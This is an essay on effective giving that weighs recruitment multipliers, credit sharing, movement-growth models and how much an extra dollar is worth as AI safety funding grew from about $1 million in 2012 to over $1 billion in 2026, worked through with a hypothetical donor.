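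Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been important to AI safety in this way. He became interested after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and arranging to meet him. In an early investigation of AI risk, Open Philanthropy described Tallinn as a major donor to the institute who went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. At the time of the investigation, Yudkowsky's institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of only about $1 million a year. Tallinn has since given tens of millions of dollars to work on existential risk.

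Yudkowsky's essays may therefore have raised more money through Tallinn than through all their other readers combined. People tell Tallinn's story because he gave so much, and they don't hear about the essays that wealthy people read and forgot, so his example doesn't show that writing essays has an enormous multiplier.

Suppose an organisation spends $100,000 a year on essays, which bring in $500,000 a year from ordinary readers. Each year there is also a 2 per cent chance that they persuade someone who will give $20 million. The expected multiplier is

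($500,000 + 0.02 × $20,000,000) ÷ $100,000 = 9

An evaluator would measure a multiplier of 5 in most years and 205 in a year when the organisation finds its large donor, but never 9. There is an 82 per cent chance that the organisation finds no large donor in ten years. Its staff might then reasonably conclude that the essays have a multiplier of 5, while a luckier organisation with the same prospects might conclude that the multiplier is 25 or more.

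Whitfield excluded every pledger who gave more than $1 million a year on average. Only two of them had answered the survey, and both said that the charity had not affected how much they gave. Whitfield also excluded an anonymous gift of about $10 million. If the charity had caused all of that gift, the multiplier for 2023–2024 would have been about 8.5 instead of 6. In the 2025 evaluation, several pledgers at the $1 million level said that the charity did affect how much they gave, so the earlier exclusions may have left out some of the charity's most important successes.

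The multiplier also depends on the period evaluated. Giving What We Can's *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* recommends evaluating one calendar year by default. That works for an organisation with thousands of small donors, but one that depends on a few large donors may look ten times better or worse from one year to the next.

A recruiter like Ruth, who might persuade five or ten people in her life, cannot rely on the average, because she will most likely find no very large donor. If she knows people who are already rich and want to give, advising them may be a better use of her time than asking for pledges. The largest donor she recruits could also do harm, as Sam Bankman-Fried did after MacAskill encouraged him to earn to give.

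### Who can claim the gift

Someone persuaded Tallinn, who then helped to found the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk later gave the institute $10 million for AI safety grants. Musk can claim credit for the full amount on the grounds that the grants would not have existed without his money, and the institute's founders can do the same on the grounds that he needed an organization to give it to. If Yudkowsky's essays were necessary for Tallinn's involvement, and Tallinn's involvement for the institute, Yudkowsky could also claim the $10 million. Each claim might be true, but together they add up to much more than $10 million.

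Matching funds have the same problem. Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) invited readers to "double your impact" by giving while a group of backers matched each donation, up to a total of $125,000. If readers filled the match, the institute would receive $250,000. The readers could claim credit for all of it, since the backers had promised to pay only if the readers did. If the readers would not have given without a match, the backers could also claim credit for all of it, and the two groups together would be claiming $500,000.

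The readers doubled their impact only if the backers would otherwise have kept the money. If the backers would have given the institute $125,000 anyway, a reader's dollar added only one dollar. One reader complained about the artificial sense of urgency but still donated. Another had Google match a gift of about $1,000. That match was more likely to be extra money, because Google probably would not have given it to the institute otherwise.

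Whitfield accepts this kind of double counting. If a donor would have given nothing had either Giving What We Can or GiveWell not existed, Giving What We Can counts the whole gift, and GiveWell could do the same. Whitfield reasons that as long as GiveWell exists, the whole gift depends on Giving What We Can, so Giving What We Can should consider the full amount when deciding how much effort to put into securing it. But a funder who adds up the claims of several organisations will overestimate their combined effect. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* counts more than 70 organisations that promote effective giving, and many of them must share donors.

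Giving What We Can does avoid some double counting within its own work. It advises partner organisations to claim $10,000 for bringing in a new pledger, and it keeps the other $5,000 for helping that person continue to give. To avoid counting a gift both when it is pledged and when it is paid, it estimates its impact once from all the future gifts of new pledgers and once from the gifts that existing pledgers make during the period, and averages the two. If both estimates always had half the weight, each gift would count once in total. But in 2020–2022 the estimate from future gifts had a weight of only a third, so a gift pledged in 2021 and paid in 2024 counts for a third in the first evaluation and a half in the second, or five-sixths in total.

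Some effective altruists have proposed using Shapley values to divide credit. Each participant gets credit for what their arrival adds, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. For example, if a donor gives $9,000 only because a recruiter persuaded her and an evaluator found her a charity, the donation requires all three, so whoever joins last adds the full $9,000. Each of them joins last in a third of the orders and so gets credit for $3,000.

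The method also corrects the opposite error. Suppose two recruiters approach the same donor and either could have persuaded her alone. The ordinary counterfactual test gives each recruiter zero credit, because the other would have succeeded anyway. Shapley's method divides the $9,000 gift into $1,500 for each recruiter and $6,000 for the donor. Its shares add up to the gift in both cases, which counterfactual claims do not always do.

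Shapley values can also prevent a group from wasting money. Suppose the recruiter, the evaluator and the donor would each have to spend $4,000 to make the $9,000 gift possible. All three might go ahead, spending $12,000 in total, because the whole gift depends on each of them. Shapley values would credit each with only $3,000, which is less than they would spend, so none of them would go ahead.

Critics object that credit is the wrong guide for a person making a choice. Suppose the donor and the evaluator have already spent their $4,000 each, and the recruiter can now bring about a $9,000 gift for $4,000. She should do it, although her Shapley share of $3,000 is less than her cost. The shares also depend on whom one counts. If the gift also needed a web developer to build the donation page, each of the four would get $2,250, and the recruiter's work would seem to have lost a quarter of its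 value although it had not changed. The method also requires an estimate of what every combination of participants would have achieved, and the number of combinations grows from eight with three participants to 1,024 with ten.

A recruiter deciding how to spend her evenings should therefore count only the donations that would be lost if she did not recruit, given what the others would do without her. Shapley values are more useful to a funder who pays for several recruiters, evaluators and charities at once and wants to avoid paying for the same donation more than once.

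## Recruiting people who recruit others: the compounding argument

A giving multiplier counts what recruits donate, but not what the people they persuade donate. If each recruit finds another, the total could grow far beyond what the first recruiter could do alone. In *The haste consideration*, a post for 80,000 Hours, Matt Wage (2012) used this possibility to argue that an altruist's next two years may matter more than the rest of their career.

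### Wage's two worlds

Wage compares two lives Ruth could lead. In the first, she does nothing altruistic for two years and then spends the rest of her life doing as much good as she can. In the second, she spends the two years persuading people and wins over one person who is at least as effective as she is and who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. Ruth then does nothing altruistic for the rest of her life. From that point her recruit does at least as much good as she would have done in the first life, so the second life is at least as good.

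Many people object that Ruth might have gone on to persuade ten people in the first life. Wage answers that the recruit would then do something at least as good as persuading ten people. This is true by definition, because being as effective as Ruth includes being as good at recruiting.

The empirical claim is that Ruth can find such a person in two years. Wage thought most people could do it in less time if they were strategic, but he offered no data. His definition makes such a person harder to find, since the recruit has to match Ruth's ability, judgement and dedication. The recruit may also lose interest, as many of Giving What We Can's pledgers seem to within five years. But Ruth may too, so the recruit only has to stay committed for as long as she probably would have.

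If the claim is true, two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as everything Ruth would do afterwards, and so at least as much as any later two-year period. Wage concluded that a career has a major disadvantage if it requires years of study with no altruistic work. On this view, Ruth would give up a lot by doing a doctorate to get into AI research.

### Exponential and logistic growth

Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, restates the argument as a rate of return. If it takes n years to create another person like oneself, the yearly rate r is given by

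(1 + r)ⁿ = 2

For two years, r is about 41 per cent. At that rate, one activist would become about a million in 40 years.

Tomasik tests this kind of reasoning against the past. If a movement in the 1970s was growing by 50 per cent a year, a year's work in 1975 should have been worth 58 times as much as a year's work in 1985, and almost 200,000 times as much as one in 2005. He finds this implausible for nearly everyone. A possible exception is someone like the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the modern animal-rights movement, but Tomasik presumes the movement would have emerged without him, perhaps a few years later.

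Growth has to slow down when a movement runs out of people it can persuade. A movement that starts with N members and grows at a yearly rate g without limit has, after t years,

members = N × (1 + g)ᵗ

If only K people can ever be persuaded, growth may instead follow an S-shaped logistic curve:

members = K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ N − 1) ÷ (1 + g)ᵗ)

Suppose a movement has 100 members and initially grows by about 50 per cent a year. In the logistic case, it can persuade at most 10,000 people. The table shows its size on each curve and how many more members it would have if it had started with 101.

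| Years later | Members, exponential | Extra from one early recruit | Members, logistic | Extra from one early recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 759 | 8 | 712 | 7 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 58 | 3,681 | 23 |
| 20 | 332,526 | 3,325 | 9,711 | 3 |
| 30 | 19.2 million | 191,751 | 9,995 | 0.05 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first five years, so early growth figures are weak evidence of how large a movement will become. On the logistic curve, the extra membership from the early recruit peaks at about 25 people after 11 years and then almost disappears, because nearly everyone who can be persuaded has joined by then, with or without that recruit. The recruit only brings the plateau forward by about nine days.

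Nine days of work by 10,000 people is still about 245 years' work, or six long careers. Someone recruited when the movement already has 5,000 members adds only about five years' work, because other members would soon have persuaded most of the remaining candidates. Early recruits are therefore worth much more than late ones even under logistic growth. Owen Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), using a model of how many people know about a movement and how favourably they see it. He thought young movements should give growth heavy weight in their decisions, but that direct work is usually better in mature ones. In 2017 he added that large movements spend more effort on coordination, so doubling a movement's size may fall well short of doubling its value.

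The 245 years also depend on the plateau lasting. Tomasik uses a series that rises from 1 to 50 over eight periods, stays at 50 for the rest of time, and totals 884. Starting one period ahead raises the total by 5.5 per cent, to 933, although someone who saw only the first few periods would have expected it to double. But Tomasik points out that most past social movements have died out, either because they won or because people lost interest. If a movement will rise and fade the same way whenever it starts, starting early makes its work happen sooner but doesn't add to the total.

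### What happened to the movement's growth

Ryan Carey, who had recruited friends to effective altruism as a student, wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* (2021) that nobody in the movement seemed to believe the argument any more. The movement had grown by more than 50 per cent a year around 2010 but by about 10 per cent a year in 2018–2020. Over ten years, one recruit becomes 58 people at 50 per cent growth and fewer than three at 10 per cent.

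Growth has since picked up. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that engagement with the centre's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. The figure covers one organisation's programmes, which may grow faster or slower than the movement.

Carey concluded too early that AI safety had levelled off in a similar way. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the field grew by 3,000 per cent between 2017 and 2025, from a few dozen full-time workers to more than a thousand. That is roughly 50 per cent a year, as fast as effective altruism grew in its early days.

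Even so, Ruth cannot infer from the growth rate how many people each recruit will bring in. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the growth to public interest in AI after advanced language models arrived. People who joined because a chatbot alarmed them would have joined whether or not the field had one more member in 2017. The field may also run out of jobs and supervisors long before it runs out of people to persuade.

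Carey's experience suggests another limit. He was most effective at recruiting close friends from school and a local LessWrong group, and his later efforts seemed to achieve less than his direct work. If Ruth needs three months to persuade one friend, a year for a second and three years for a third, her average is 17 months, which is within Wage's two years, but the third friend takes longer than that. Carey very roughly suggested that some students should spend about a month of full-time work on recruiting and others about a year.

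More systematic evidence indicates that recruiting changes careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such recruitment, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that the team funded, and 25 per cent named a university group. The team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and people may have named its grantees because it was running the survey. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022.

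Wage's two-year test can be roughly applied to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. 80,000 Hours says that the courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of these about 10 per cent more likely to join, BlueDot has added nearly 100 careers. Even if it had employed all seven of its current staff for five years, each extra career would have taken about four months of staff time. But the 10 per cent is only an assumption. At 1 per cent, each career would have taken three and a half years of staff time, too long to pass Wage's test even if every recruit were as effective as BlueDot's staff.

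Recruiters also need something to recruit people to. The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, commented on Wage's post that a movement would attract more people if perhaps half of its effort went into the work itself. Cotton-Barratt likewise thought that showing useful work is possible may be one of the best ways to build a movement in a field without a track record. Ruth's research could therefore attract people to the field even if she never asked anyone to join.

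### When recruits keep their old views

Carey also found that recruits often do not follow a recruiter's later changes of view. Effective altruism's leaders had reminded members that they were there to help answer a question. Members became set in their habits anyway, and when leaders moved to what they believed were higher priorities, people complained that the new message did not represent the movement. This undermines Wage's comparison. If Ruth later decides that regulation matters more than technical research, she will no longer consider a recruit who stays in technical research as effective as she is.

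A commenter called AGB replied that a change of view can make recruiting look better. Suppose that in 2015 someone can either work on cause P for a year or spend the year recruiting people who will do two years of work at her level. By 2020 she has moved to cause Q, which she thinks is ten times as valuable, but only a quarter of her recruits have moved with her. Their contribution to Q has shrunk from two years to six months, but measured in years of work on P it is worth

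2 × 0.25 × 10 = 5 years

Recruiting has therefore done five times as much good as a year of direct work on P. She had expected it to do twice as much. The calculation leaves out the recruits who stayed with P. Even without counting them, recruiting would do as much good as the direct work if 5 per cent of recruits moved. AGB accepted that direct work would do more good if 99 per cent stayed with P, but thought that implausible.

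The reply assumes that the recruits do all their work after the change of view. If they had already done half of it on P, the total would be 3.5 years instead of 5. A tenfold difference between causes is plausible, since Tomasik says his own estimates of cost-effectiveness have changed by factors of 1.5 to 100. He takes this as a reason for patience, because what a person learns in a few years may be worth more than an early start.

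Carey accepted AGB's point and added a note to his post saying that this reason did not count against the haste consideration itself. But he thought recruits change their views only a little, and that few people who join because of one cause will switch to another. He also argued that recruiting makes the recruiter's own ideas more rigid and takes time she could have spent thinking. He concluded that recruiting was "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty". Neither had data on how many recruits switch.

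### If advanced AI comes soon

Advanced AI could arrive before recruits have had time to recruit many others. If it arrived in three years, one recruit would have become only about three people. But Tomasik noticed that such a deadline might also rescue part of Wage's argument. If AI settles humanity's future when it arrives, the movement's size at that moment matters more than the work it would have done over the following centuries. In the logistic example, an early recruit means 23 more members if AI arrives in ten years, while the movement is still growing fast, but only three more if it arrives in twenty.

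Compounding adds even less when growth is slower. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that MacAskill co-wrote, puts effective altruism's historical growth at 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, one recruit becomes at most two people in three years, but between three and fifteen in twelve years. Most of the expected benefit of compounding therefore comes from futures in which AI arrives late.

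Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if this happens by 2035 or 2045. Many students who join a university group in autumn 2026 will still be studying at the end of 2027. Forecasts of early automation therefore weaken the case for the kind of recruitment that Coefficient Giving's respondents named most often. They have less effect on the case for recruiting an experienced manager who can change jobs within months.

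Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), warns against planning for a single date. He puts the chance that AI will transform the world within five years at about one in five, and his median date is 2038. A project that produces results after five years therefore keeps about 80 per cent of its value. He grants that over three years most movement building achieves less than quicker options, but Giving What We Can took 17 years to reach its current membership of more than 10,000.

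The same odds affect when to donate. Suppose a donor can give $100 now or invest it for five years at 5 per cent a year after inflation. The money grows to $128, but if there is a one-in-five chance that it comes too late, its expected value is $102, so waiting is about as good as giving now. If the chance is one in two, the expected value falls to $64 and giving now is better.

Even at Ord's odds, a donor may have reason to give now if money does more good while the field is small. Tomasik quotes Nate Soares of MIRI as saying he would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years, partly because early funding would give MIRI more influence over the field as it grew. Ord also thinks direct work is worth more now, while fewer people are doing it.

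Forethought is less sure that forecasts of AI arriving soon favour donors. It expects people to be scarcer than money if AI does arrive soon, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time left. It advises experienced researchers who can start at once to focus on scenarios where AI arrives early, and funders to focus on those where it arrives closer to 2035.

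## What one more dollar is worth as total funding grows

In 2012, a donation of $60,000 would have noticeably increased the Singularity Institute's budget. In 2026, Coefficient Giving expects to commit about that much to AI safety every half hour on average. Ruth can still donate the same sum, but the value of one more dollar may have fallen a lot. How far it has fallen depends on how many new people and projects there are to use the additional money.

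### Diminishing returns

Funders who choose well pay for the best projects first, so later dollars go to weaker ones. A simple way to describe this is to assume that total impact rises with the logarithm of total funding, F:

total impact = k × ln(F)

Here k is a constant. Each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good, whether the field goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $500 million to $1 billion. The good done by one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

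marginal value of a dollar = k ÷ F

If funding rises from $9 million to $1 billion, a dollar does 1/111 as much good. Ruth would have to give about $6.7 million to do as much good as $60,000 did before.

Nobody has measured this curve for AI safety, and the estimate depends heavily on its shape. If impact rose with the square root of funding instead, the same growth would make a dollar about 10.5 times less valuable, rather than 111 times. Neither curve accounts for the people who do the research.

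### Adding people to the model

Economists often describe output that needs both money and people with a formula like this:

output = F^a × L^(1−a)

L is the number of suitable workers, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much output depends on money. If a is 0.5, then 1 per cent more money raises output by about half a per cent, and so does 1 per cent more people. The formula gives the value of adding a little of either:

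one more dollar adds a × (L ÷ F)^(1−a)

one more worker adds (1−a) × (F ÷ L)^a

More money makes each worker more valuable, because workers have more to work with. More workers make each dollar more valuable, because someone can put it to use. Dividing the worker's contribution by the dollar's gives the worker's worth in dollars:

value of a worker = ((1−a) ÷ a) × (F ÷ L)

When a is 0.5, one more worker is worth as much as a donation equal to the field's current funding per worker. The formula holds total funding, F, fixed, so the new worker's salary comes out of money the field already has.

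Suppose a is 0.5 and Ruth can either donate $60,000 a year to a field or join it as a suitable worker. The table shows how much output, in arbitrary units, each choice would add in three invented fields.

| Total funding | Suitable workers | Funding per worker | Donating adds | Working adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 100 | $40,000 | 149 | 100 |
| $40 million | 100 | $400,000 | 47 | 315 |
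| $40 million | 1,000 | $40,000 | 150 | 100 |

If the field has 100 workers, Ruth should donate when total funding is $4 million and do direct work when it is $40 million. She should switch when funding passes $6 million, because one more worker then does more good than her $60,000 donation. But if the workforce also grows tenfold, donating is better again, and her donation does as much good as it did in the small field.

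These results assume that nobody would have replaced Ruth. In the field with $40 million and 100 workers, her donation is worth 15 per cent of a worker. Direct work is therefore better only if at least 15 per cent of the work she does there would not have been done without her. A new graduate might fall below that, but an experienced research manager probably would not.

The answer also depends on a, which nobody has estimated for AI safety. If a is 0.25, a worker is worth three times the funding per worker, so Ruth should do direct work even if the field has $4 million. If a is 0.75, a worker is worth a third of the funding per worker. Ruth should then donate if the field has $4 million, but do direct work if it has $40 million, because a worker is then worth about $133,000.

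*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a LessWrong post last updated in January 2025, proposes a similar test, which is whether the field would gain more from one more talented person or from that person's salary, perhaps $100,000. According to the post, the answer depends on how high one sets the bar for talent. If the bar is low, L is large and money looks scarce, but raising the bar shrinks L until people look scarce instead.

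The post also describes an argument that a shortage of people may result from a shortage of money to train them. A place on the MATS fellowship cost $40,800 in 2025. If four in ten places produce a worker the field would otherwise have lacked, an average place yields $160,000 worth of work a year in the field with $40 million and 100 workers, about four times its cost. Donors can therefore pay to train more workers, but only as fast as experienced researchers can supervise them. The post suggests that these supervisors may be the scarcest of all, since MATS turned away about 400 of its 460 applicants in summer 2023 even though the programme cost less than $1 million.

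### Funding from 2012 to 2026

No single count covers the whole period. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated spending in the early years. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives figures for 2017 and 2025, and the LessWrong overview covers 2022 and 2023. For 2024 and 2026, the best source is the largest funder's own account, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

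| Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2012 | roughly $1 million | Yearly budget of the Singularity Institute | Open Philanthropy |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the institute, by then called MIRI, and FHI | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending by more than 50 organisations, including companies | Centre for Effective Altruism |
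| 2017 | about $9 million | Gifts from all donors | 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | about $32 million | AI grants by the FTX Future Fund, February to August | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2023 | about $76 million | AI grants by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments by Coefficient Giving alone | Coefficient Giving |
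| 2025 | over $400 million | Giving by Coefficient Giving alone | 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Commitments planned by Coefficient Giving alone | Coefficient Giving |

The 2012 figure is the least certain, and comes from Open Philanthropy's early investigation of AI risk a few years later. The estimates for 2014 and 2016 measure what organisations spent, not what donors gave. They include safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, counted at very roughly $300,000 each. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned that several researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to companies, which raised total spending considerably but may have had a smaller effect on output.

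Funding swung sharply in 2022 and 2023. The FTX Future Fund gave more to AI safety in about six months than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money, gave in all of 2023. Anyone who decided in the summer of 2022 that the field had enough money was relying partly on FTX funding, which ended when FTX collapsed a few months later.

The figures for 2023 and 2024 make growth look faster than it was. The overview's count from public grant records puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving at $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, a rise of 38 per cent. Coefficient's own figure of $168 million for 2024 also covers security and the recruitment and training of new people, and it may include grants missing from the public records.

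There are also several figures for 2025. Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that it had given over $400 million, but had not published that number by August 2026. It has published a figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gets $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's funds, one of which ($85 million) covers catastrophic risks more broadly. The public database behind that sum is incomplete. A comment on a post by Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, warned that it might be missing up to half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

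Coefficient's own series is the most consistent, and it rose sixfold in two years, from $168 million to $351 million to over $1 billion. These figures are commitments, though, and some cover several years of work. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends, will receive $68 million over three. If the average commitment lasted two years, $1 billion would pay for about $500 million of work a year.

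Other funders are growing too. Manifund expects thirteen funders to give amounts in 2026 that add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. These totals count some money twice, because a few of the funders pass on grants they receive from others. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from July, observed that most of the large funders had been in the field for a long time. The exception was the OpenAI Foundation, which may be an early sign of much larger giving from AI-company fortunes.

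### Why a dollar may have kept much of its value

On the logarithmic formula, growth from $9 million in 2017 to $570 million in 2025 would have cut the value of a dollar by more than 98 per cent. But the workforce grew about 31-fold in the same period, according to 80,000 Hours' estimate of the field's growth. Funding grew about 63-fold. In the model with people, if a is 0.5, the value of a dollar in 2025 compared with 2017 is

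√(31 ÷ 63) ≈ 0.70

A dollar would have kept more than two thirds of its value over eight years. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because companies and governments pay many of the new workers, and many of the workers are inexperienced. If the number of people able to lead projects grew only tenfold, a dollar would have kept about 40 per cent of its value.

Money can also grow much faster than a workforce. If funding more than triples in 2026, as Manifund's figures suggest, and the number of suitable workers rises by half, a dollar loses about a third of its value in one year. So a comparison between a job and a donation can go out of date within a year or two.

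The number of things worth funding has grown as well. Suppose the field has n separate lines of research, each with logarithmic returns, and funders divide the money equally between them. Then

marginal value of a dollar = k × n ÷ F

so doubling both the funding and the number of equally promising lines leaves the value of a dollar unchanged. In 2014, MIRI and FHI did almost all the work. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, while spending had risen less than fourfold. Many of these programmes were small, and nobody knows whether they were as good as the older ones, but a donor clearly had more choice.

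When the blogger thezvi helped SFF choose grants in 2021, he found few great opportunities. Three years later, he found "an embarrassment of riches", according to *The Big Nonprofits Post* (thezvi, 2024). There were more than twice as many applications, they were consistently better, and nearly all the applicants wanted to expand. Evidence from 2026 also suggests that good small projects are plentiful. That summer, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, had $1 million to give away. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 received money.

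Coefficient wrote in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Another dollar may do very little for a project that needs a founder or a senior researcher until it finds one, while a small project whose applicant is ready to start can use the dollar immediately.

Costs have risen too, but on the logarithmic formula this doesn't change the value of an extra dollar. If every salary doubled, $1 billion would pay for only as much research as $500 million did before. An extra piece of research would then be worth twice as much, but a dollar would buy only half as much research.

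The case is different when costs rise because researchers have found something new worth buying. Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets as well as higher salaries. If more computing lets the same researchers run more useful experiments, output depends more on money and a is higher. Suppose a rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the field with $40 million and 100 workers. Another worker would then be worth about $171,000 instead of $400,000, still nearly three times what Ruth could donate.

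A foundation that funds several causes may also keep the value of a dollar from falling too far, because it can fund a global health grant instead if its next AI grant would do less good. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient wants its health and wellbeing grants to do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. 80,000 Hours infers that Coefficient doesn't consider its AI grants much worse, since otherwise Coefficient wouldn't make them. But Coefficient doesn't calculate this multiplier for AI safety, so the inference depends on its staff comparing the causes correctly.

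### Todd's view in December 2024

Todd (2025) argued in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, first published in December 2024, that funding had not kept up with the field's growth since the arrival of ChatGPT. Many people thought, even before the growth of 2025 and 2026, that AI safety had more money than it could use well. Todd had just helped SFF choose its grants, so he had read many of the applications. SFF gave away more than $19 million in that round, against a target of $5 million to $15 million, and Todd thought good projects still lacked money.

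He attributed this to how concentrated the money was. More than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. Todd guessed that organisations doing that work had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other organisations to get a grant in the SFF round.

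If he was right, the best unfunded work at these organisations did 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as the last projects funded at other organisations. Ruth's $60,000 would then have done as much good as $90,000 to $180,000 spent on those last projects. She could not have learned this from the field's total funding, because some organisations can be short of money even when the field as a whole is well funded.

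The estimate came from one person's experience of one round. Todd was unsure how long the gaps would last. He expected other donors to cover the most pressing ones within a couple of years, and he saw this as a reason to give right away.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Todd had thought that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI. In 2025, FAR.AI secured commitments of more than $30 million from Coefficient and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). SFF's main round in 2026 recommended about $63 million, more than three times the 2024 amount, and Moskovitz supplied $29 million of it. Moskovitz is also helping to fund Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking scheme that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. It is run by Lightcone, one of the groups Todd listed as having lost Good Ventures' support.

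Todd's multiple of 1.5 to 3 is therefore a poor guide to late 2026. A donor can still use his method by asking how much money a particular organisation can access and why other funders have not filled the gap.

### Projects that a large foundation declines

Foundations turn down some potentially good work because it might harm their reputation or because it falls outside their strategy. Todd's list of areas that Good Ventures had dropped included Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can be sentient, outreach to secondary-school students, and the community around LessWrong and MIRI. Open Philanthropy had judged that most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell below its standard.

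An individual donor has less to lose than a foundation. If Ruth funds a project that later looks foolish, the embarrassment probably won't spread to hundreds of other grantees, but a foundation has to consider that risk with every grant. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant it had recommended to one researcher because it objected to his public statements.

But a foundation may have turned a project down for a good reason it has not made public. It may know that the founder treated staff badly, or that the work could provoke a political backlash. It also takes only one donor to fund a harmful project. If ten donors consider it independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them funds it. Ruth should ask other funders why they declined, and give their answers more weight when the project could do harm as well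 as fail.

### Very early and urgent grants

Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, according to the LessWrong overview, compared with $25,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and new projects. Todd thought that a large foundation could easily miss individuals and new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and could be too slow for urgent requests. He suggested that small donors act as "angel donors", who find promising groups early and pass them on to larger funders.

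How quickly a grant arrives can matter more than its size. A researcher with a job offer may not be able to wait three months for a grant, but a few months' pay may be enough for them to turn the job down. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers leaving a major AI company who received money to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought a slower response would probably have lost the researchers.

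Suppose Ruth gives $20,000 to a researcher, and the resulting work has a 10 per cent chance of winning a $1 million grant from a foundation. She can't count the whole expected $100,000 as her impact, because the foundation would have spent the money on something else. If this project does 30 per cent more good than the foundation's next choice, her gift adds an expected $30,000 worth of good, plus the value of the initial research. If there was an even chance that someone else would have made the same gift, she should halve that total.

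That last chance has changed a lot since Todd wrote. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. For a while, people who needed small grants had fewer places to apply, but then larger schemes opened. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants totalling about $9 million, nearly all of them in 2026. It decides on requests for up to $20,000 in about five days. SFF also lets around 40 people approve quick grants from a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Even Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, although limits on its staff's time still slow other grants.

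Ruth can no longer assume she is faster than the professionals. She may still know about a project before they do, for example if a colleague is thinking of leaving a job to work on AI safety and has not yet applied for anything. She could also pay for something too small or awkward to justify an application, such as a month's rent between two grants.

### Groups that need more than one funder

Some organisations need money from small donors even when a large foundation would pay for everything. Todd wrote that organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80 per cent of their funding from it. If Good Ventures stops funding them, they may have to dismiss most of their staff. Critics can also describe an organisation that advises governments as the voice of a single billionaire. Todd wrote that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced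 by an American funder.

Suppose a European think tank refuses to take more than half of its budget from any one source, and a foundation is willing to supply that half. Each dollar from someone else then lets the think tank accept one more from the foundation, so if Ruth gives $60,000, its budget can rise by $120,000. As with an early grant, she should count only part of the foundation's share, because the foundation would otherwise have spent that $60,000 on its next choice. If the think tank does 50 per cent more good per dollar than the next choice, Ruth's own $60,000 does as much good as $90,000 given to the next choice, and moving the foundation's $60,000 to the think tank adds another $30,000 worth of good. Her gift therefore does as much good as $120,000 given to the next choice.

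The extra dollar is worth much less if the think tank already has plenty of other supporters. Ruth can check this by asking what share of the budget its largest funder pays and whether it has ever refused money to keep that share down. Her nationality may also matter, since a German think tank that worries about American influence might prefer a German donor.

Several new funders are also trying to supply independent money. The Astralis Foundation, which focuses on Europe and Asia, pools gifts from more than a dozen donors so that none of them dominates. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and it planned to raise about $100 million in 2026. Astralis can make its grantees less dependent on Coefficient, but a think tank that gets most of its money from Astralis still depends mainly on one funder.

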